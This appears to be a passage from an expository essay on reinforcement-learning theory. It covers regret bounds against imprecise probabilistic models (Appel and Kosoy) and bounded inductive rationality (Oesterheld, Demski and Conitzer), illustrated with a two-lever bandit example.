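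Formally, a model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over observations. The model is true if the environment always picks from this set, even if it picks maliciously and in response to the agent's past. Several models can be true at once. Regret compares the agent with the best reward that the model guarantees:

$$T\,\max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \text{the agent's expected total reward}.$$

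Suppose the left lever pays 1 with probability 0.6. In one model, the right lever's probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, so the best guarantee is an average of 0.6 per step, from pulling the left lever. In a second model, the right lever's probability can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, so pulling it guarantees an average of 0.8. If its true probability is 0.9, both models are correct, and an agent with low regret against both must earn nearly 0.8 per step.

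The algorithm imitates a prediction market to keep an estimate of how the environment behaves. It chooses action probabilities so that, for each model, the agent either earns nearly what the model guarantees or expects to see evidence against that model. If a model's sets include everything the estimate predicts, the model can't be refuted, so the agent has to earn nearly what it guarantees.

For environments that restart after every $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes, the regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound was of order $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with 10 states, two actions and a million episodes of 10 steps, the new bound is 4.5% of the largest possible reward and the previous one is 27%. The corresponding figure for PSRL was 1.4%, but PSRL requires exact models and a correct prior.

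Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that the algorithm isn't computationally efficient and that their upper and lower bounds don't match. At least one model must still be true, but this requirement is much weaker when models can leave some things unspecified.

The standard can also be too easy to meet, because a vague model is more likely to be true but guarantees less. If the designer supplies only the first of the two lever models, an agent that always pulls left has no regret, yet over 10,000 steps it earns 3,000 units less than it would by pulling right. This is the same loss as in the example with two wrong candidates.

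### Testing promises of reward

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from a different failure of the usual theory, which assumes that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of its beliefs. This assumption leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent, as it does when other players predict what the agent will do. They instead require, roughly, that the agent test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate.

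A hypothesis can therefore be useful without describing the whole environment. In the example with two wrong candidates, "pull right and earn 0.8" is enough. An agent that tests it finds that the right lever yields 0.9 on average, so it has a reason to keep pulling that lever even without a correct model of either one. Optimistic agents test predicted rewards in a similar way, but this agent doesn't need a list of candidates that includes the true environment.

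The requirement to test everything is dangerous in environments with traps, such as heaven and hell, where "curse and earn 1" is a very simple hypothesis. The requirement to test infinitely often also doesn't limit how long a good hypothesis can go untested, so it alone does not guarantee anything about the first 10,000 steps.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies that agents of this kind can converge to when they interact with each other. Folk theorems in game theory typically allow a wide range of outcomes, from full cooperation to mutual punishment. A designer who wants two such agents to cooperate therefore needs a reason beyond the theorem to expect that they will.
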